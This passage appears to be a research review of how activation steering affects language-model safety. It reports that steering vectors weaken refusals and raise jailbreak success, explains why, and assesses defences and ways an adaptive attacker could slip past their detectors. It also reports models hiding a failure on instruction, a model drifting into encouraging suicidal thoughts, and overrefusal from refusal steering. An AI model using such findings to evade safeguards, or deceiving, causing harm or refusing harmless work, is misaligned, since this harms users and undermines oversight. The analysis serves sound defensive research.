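The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weakened safety.

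Attacks that adapt to the model can exploit small weaknesses because they need to succeed only once. If each rewritten prompt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 of them would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If each had a 5% chance, that would rise to 92%. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why a low attack success rate on direct requests is weak evidence of safety.

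The three main models date from 2023 and 2024. Xiong and colleagues also tested the compliance vector on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from 2025, with 50 requests. Attack success rose from 0% to 6% (three of 50) on direct requests and from 62% to 84% under the automated attack. So the effect appears in at least one newer model, although the sample is small.

The size of the effect also depends on the measure. On another set of harmful requests, unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% according to one automatic judge and 86% according to another. Steering reduced refusals in all three models according to both judges, but by the second judge's ratings, the JSON vector reduced them by only 3 to 5 percentage points, much less than its effect on attack success would suggest.

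### The role of the first few tokens

Xiong and colleagues explain the loss of safety with a hypothesis from earlier work by Qi and colleagues, which holds that safety training mainly affects the beginning of an answer. The probability of an answer y to a request x can be split after its first k tokens:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

A model that opens its response with a refusal usually continues refusing, but if steering makes a helpful or formatted opening more likely, the model tends to continue from that instead. Steering could therefore lead to a harmful answer even if it had little direct effect on later tokens. It can also cause a refusal in the same way. In Zhu and Zhu's opioid example, steering one prompt token was enough to start a refusal, which the model then continued.

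To test the idea, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful answers written by another model. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The divergence was highest at the first few tokens and then fell quickly for both vectors.

This fits the hypothesis but does not establish it. KL divergence measures how much a prediction changed, not whether refusals lost probability. A JSON vector should change the opening anyway, because a JSON answer starts differently from ordinary prose. A more direct test would leave the opening unsteered and check whether the extra harmful answers disappear.

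The second piece of evidence comes from the prompts' hidden states. In unsteered Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless requests at every layer. After steering, many harmful requests moved toward the harmless ones. On a two-dimensional map of one late layer, 60.8% crossed the boundary with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. The map was made with t-SNE, which distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues treat it only as an illustration.

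One partial remedy, tested on Llama 3 8B, was a vector built from 50 harmless requests with helpful replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. With this vector, direct requests had an attack success rate of 5%, compared with 36% for the original compliance vector and 4% without steering. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with the new vector, 93% with the original and 73% without steering.

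These results look better than those of Goyal and Daumé, whose protected vectors still weakened safety. But the new vector reduced refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 1%, a difference of one request in the test. It may have been safer partly because it changed little. A harder overrefusal test would show whether it offers a real compromise between reducing overrefusal and preserving safety.

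### Overlap with the refusal direction

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* gives a geometric explanation. It applied contrastive activation addition to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. None of the vectors targeted refusal. The researchers tested the steered models on 100 harmful requests, both directly and with two fixed adversarial templates.

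On direct requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, it could raise the rate by up to 57 points or lower it by up to 50. The vectors' names did not reliably predict their effects. Steering toward sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful.

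The researchers then compared each vector with the model's refusal direction, the mean difference between hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Attack success tended to rise with vectors pointing away from refusal and fall with those pointing toward it. For one of the templates, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in this effect on five models, but almost none on the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B.

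The relationship was steeper in larger models. On Qwen2.5 32B, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity corresponded to a drop in attack success of about 19 points per unit of steering strength, compared with less than 4 points on Llama 2 7B.

To test whether the overlap caused the effect, the researchers removed it from each vector. If r is the refusal direction with length 1, the new vector is

v − (v · r)r

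For example, if v is (3, 1) and r is (0, 1), the new vector is (3, 0). Removing the component along r reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap therefore causes only part of the effect. Other directions may also influence refusals, or later layers may recreate the removed component.

Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal vector did not predict its effect on refusals. This seems to contradict the strong correlation in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, but the studies used different methods. Ong and colleagues used about 50 vectors per model and a mixture of ordinary and borderline prompts. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* used only about nine vectors per model, judging by its reported statistics, and its strongest result comes from adversarial prompts. It also chose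 its refusal direction by testing which candidate controlled refusals best. A strong negative similarity is still a reason to test a vector with particular care.

The first-token and geometric explanations are compatible, because moving a hidden state away from refusal would make an answer less likely to start with a refusal. Xiong and colleagues did not measure how much their JSON vector overlapped with a refusal direction, so it is unclear whether this mechanism explains their results.

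### Whether steering itself survives altered prompts

Steering can also serve as a defence, but only if it keeps working when the prompt changes. To test whether it does, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, set each method's strength on ordinary data and kept the same strength for reworded, translated and otherwise altered prompts. They compared four ways of building steering vectors on six models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. All the tests were multiple-choice.

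Some steering methods failed even on unaltered questions. On hallucination questions, Llama 2 7B gave the target answer an average probability of 0.59 without steering. Contrastive activation addition raised this to 0.78, but a vector from principal component analysis lowered it to 0.36. Adding a role prompt to the questions reduced the probability under contrastive activation addition from 0.78 to 0.67 on Llama 2 7B and from 0.80 to 0.75 on Gemma 7B. The probability barely changed on Qwen2.5 7B, where steering had raised it only from 0.46 to 0.52.

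An operator who calibrates a defence on clean prompts may therefore overestimate how well it works against adversarial ones. But these tests scored the choice between given answers, so they do not measure how much harmful text a weakened defence would let through.

### Adding refusal at every token

The simplest defence adds a vector toward refusal on every prompt. Its main drawback is that the model also refuses harmless requests. *PatchBench* (2026), which includes this method as a control, reports that it can achieve high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worsens answers to harmless ones. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a vector aligned with refusal lowered attack success but sharply raised false refusals in Qwen models.

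*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes adding one direction for refusing unsafe requests and another for refusing questions the model cannot answer. Adding either one made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted. The increase in refusals was large for Llama models, moderate for Qwen and smaller for Gemma. The choice of direction also affected the reason the model gave for refusing, so a poorly chosen one could make a model respond to an unsafe request by saying it doesn't know the answer.

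Tests on adversarial prompts have given mixed results. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), steering a Gemma model with a refusal-inducing direction made it refuse about 34% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which did not adapt to the defence. GPT-OSS refused 53%, but its results on harmless prompts did not pass a manual inspection, so it is unclear how much steering increased overrefusal.

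*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that in models that write out their reasoning before answering, refusals depend on both the hidden state and the written reasoning. Steering the hidden state had less effect when the reasoning stayed fixed than when the model could rewrite it under steering. These experiments steered away from refusal, but the written reasoning might also weaken steering toward refusal. Results from older chat models may therefore not carry over to reasoning models, whether they are steered toward or away from refusal.

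### Steering only when a condition is met

Conditional steering can reduce overrefusal, because a good detector leaves harmless requests unsteered and lets the operator push harder on the rest.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests this defence against one family of adversarial prompts on transformers and three other types of network. The gated version did not increase overrefusal in any of them, while an always-on version raised it by 99 percentage points on a model that combines two types of network. However, the paper calls its overrefusal test weak because the researchers had fitted the detector not to trigger on the same harmless prompts that they used in the test.

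In the same comparison, an existing method called conditional activation steering (CAST) left attack success at 100%, and only 9.5% of its answers were coherent. The paper attributes this failure to CAST taking its steering direction from the accumulated residual stream, whereas the more successful version takes it from what a layer has just added to the stream. The result applies to the strengths used in that comparison and does not show that CAST fails at every setting.

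A conditional defence can prevent a harmful answer only if its detector flags the request. Suppose steering prevents 90% of harmful answers when it is active. If the detector flags 95% of direct harmful requests, the system prevents 86% of the harmful answers. If the detector flags only 40% of adversarial prompts, the system prevents 36%. Goyal and Daumé's plots suggest that such a drop is a realistic risk for detectors that read hidden states, since jailbreak prompts moved the hidden states of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. An attacker who rewrites prompts in response to the model could also search for requests that the detector misses. The reported overrefusal result does not address this risk.

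### Correcting tokens throughout a conversation

A detector that checks only the prompt can't respond if the answer goes wrong later. Herbster and colleagues instead check every token and correct those on the wrong side of a threshold. Besides the reflection method and the uniform push described earlier, they tested a method that moves each misaligned token to a fixed target value. If safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer, continued correction could make up for its weaker effect on later tokens.

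In 20 five-turn conversations, a simulated user asked Llama-3.3-70B about a failure that its system prompt told it to hide. All three methods brought honesty close to the level of a model that had been told to be honest. The methods also restored compassion in 40 ten-turn conversations with system prompts that encouraged dismissiveness. In these longer conversations, coherence declined under the uniform push but held up under the other two methods.

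The honesty direction also worked in settings that had not been used to build it:

| Setting | Measure | No steering | Reflection | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to lie (MASK) | Honesty score | 53.6% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Same test after harmful fine-tuning | Honesty score | 46.2% | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| Social deduction game | Wins against steered impostors | 49% | 80% | 95% |

These are some of the most encouraging results for steering as a defence, and the models are larger than in most attack studies. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, showed similar improvements on MASK and in the game. But Herbster and colleagues steered toward honesty or compassion and left refusal to future work. They also did not measure overrefusal or adapt the system prompts to the steering.

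Selecting tokens by a threshold can also fail on ordinary text. On Llama, many tokens in neutral prompts fell near or below the honesty threshold. The fixed-target method made large shifts to tokens that were already below the threshold and reduced general ability, while reflection did less harm.

### Limiting drift from the assistant persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) try to keep a model in its usual role instead of steering it toward refusal. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. The Assistant Axis is the average hidden state during the model's normal answers minus the average across the characters. A low value on this axis means the model has moved away from its usual assistant persona.

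Models stayed near the assistant end during coding and how-to questions, but often drifted away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the models' own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Steering models toward the assistant end made them more resistant to jailbreaks that asked them to adopt another persona.

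To avoid pushing a model that is already acting as an assistant, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which here sets a minimum value instead of the maximum used by Meek and colleagues. If a is the axis with length 1 and τ is the minimum, the update is

h → h + max(0, τ − h · a) a

With τ = 3, capping raises a state at 1 to 3 and leaves a state at 5 unchanged. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of values in their calibration texts, which gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. Because about a quarter of the calibration values fell below that minimum, capping can alter a lot of text if ordinary use resembles the calibration data.

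Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers without reducing the models' abilities, both in conversations that caused drift and under persona-based jailbreaks. Overrefusal needs a separate test, because a model can keep its abilities and still refuse harmless requests. A jailbreak that gets a harmful answer while the model still acts like an ordinary assistant might also never trigger the cap, and an attacker adapting to the defence could search for such prompts.

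The right minimum also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares Qwen3-32B's normal position in each language with the minimum calibrated on English, and finds that the English setting does not transfer. Capping constantly changes ordinary answers if a language's normal position is below the minimum, but lets the model drift a long way before taking effect if that position is far above it. An operator would therefore have to calibrate and test the defence separately in each language.

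### Classifier-guided and contrastive decoding

These attack and defence studies all steer hidden states, so they do not show how classifier-guided or contrastive decoding would perform under adversarial prompts. The toxicity experiments with PPLM, GeDi and DExperts used prompts that may lead a base model to write offensive text, which is a different problem from getting past a chatbot's refusal. Wachi and colleagues used adversarial prompts, but their method selects among complete answers.

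Classifier-guided decoding may have an advantage against disguised requests, because its classifier scores the answer as it is generated and could still detect harmful text. But the classifier has to detect the harm early enough to change the answer, and an adaptive attack could search for wording that it scores too favourably. A useful test would adapt the attack to the guided model and measure overrefusal at the same guidance strength.

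Contrastive decoding with a plausibility mask could fail under adversarial prompts. If a prompt made the main model assign nearly all its probability to a compliant opening, the mask would exclude every refusal, even one that the contrast strongly favoured. A looser mask would keep refusals available but also admit more implausible tokens. Contrasting predictions with and without a safety instruction could also fail, because the adversarial prompt affects both predictions and may shrink the difference between them.
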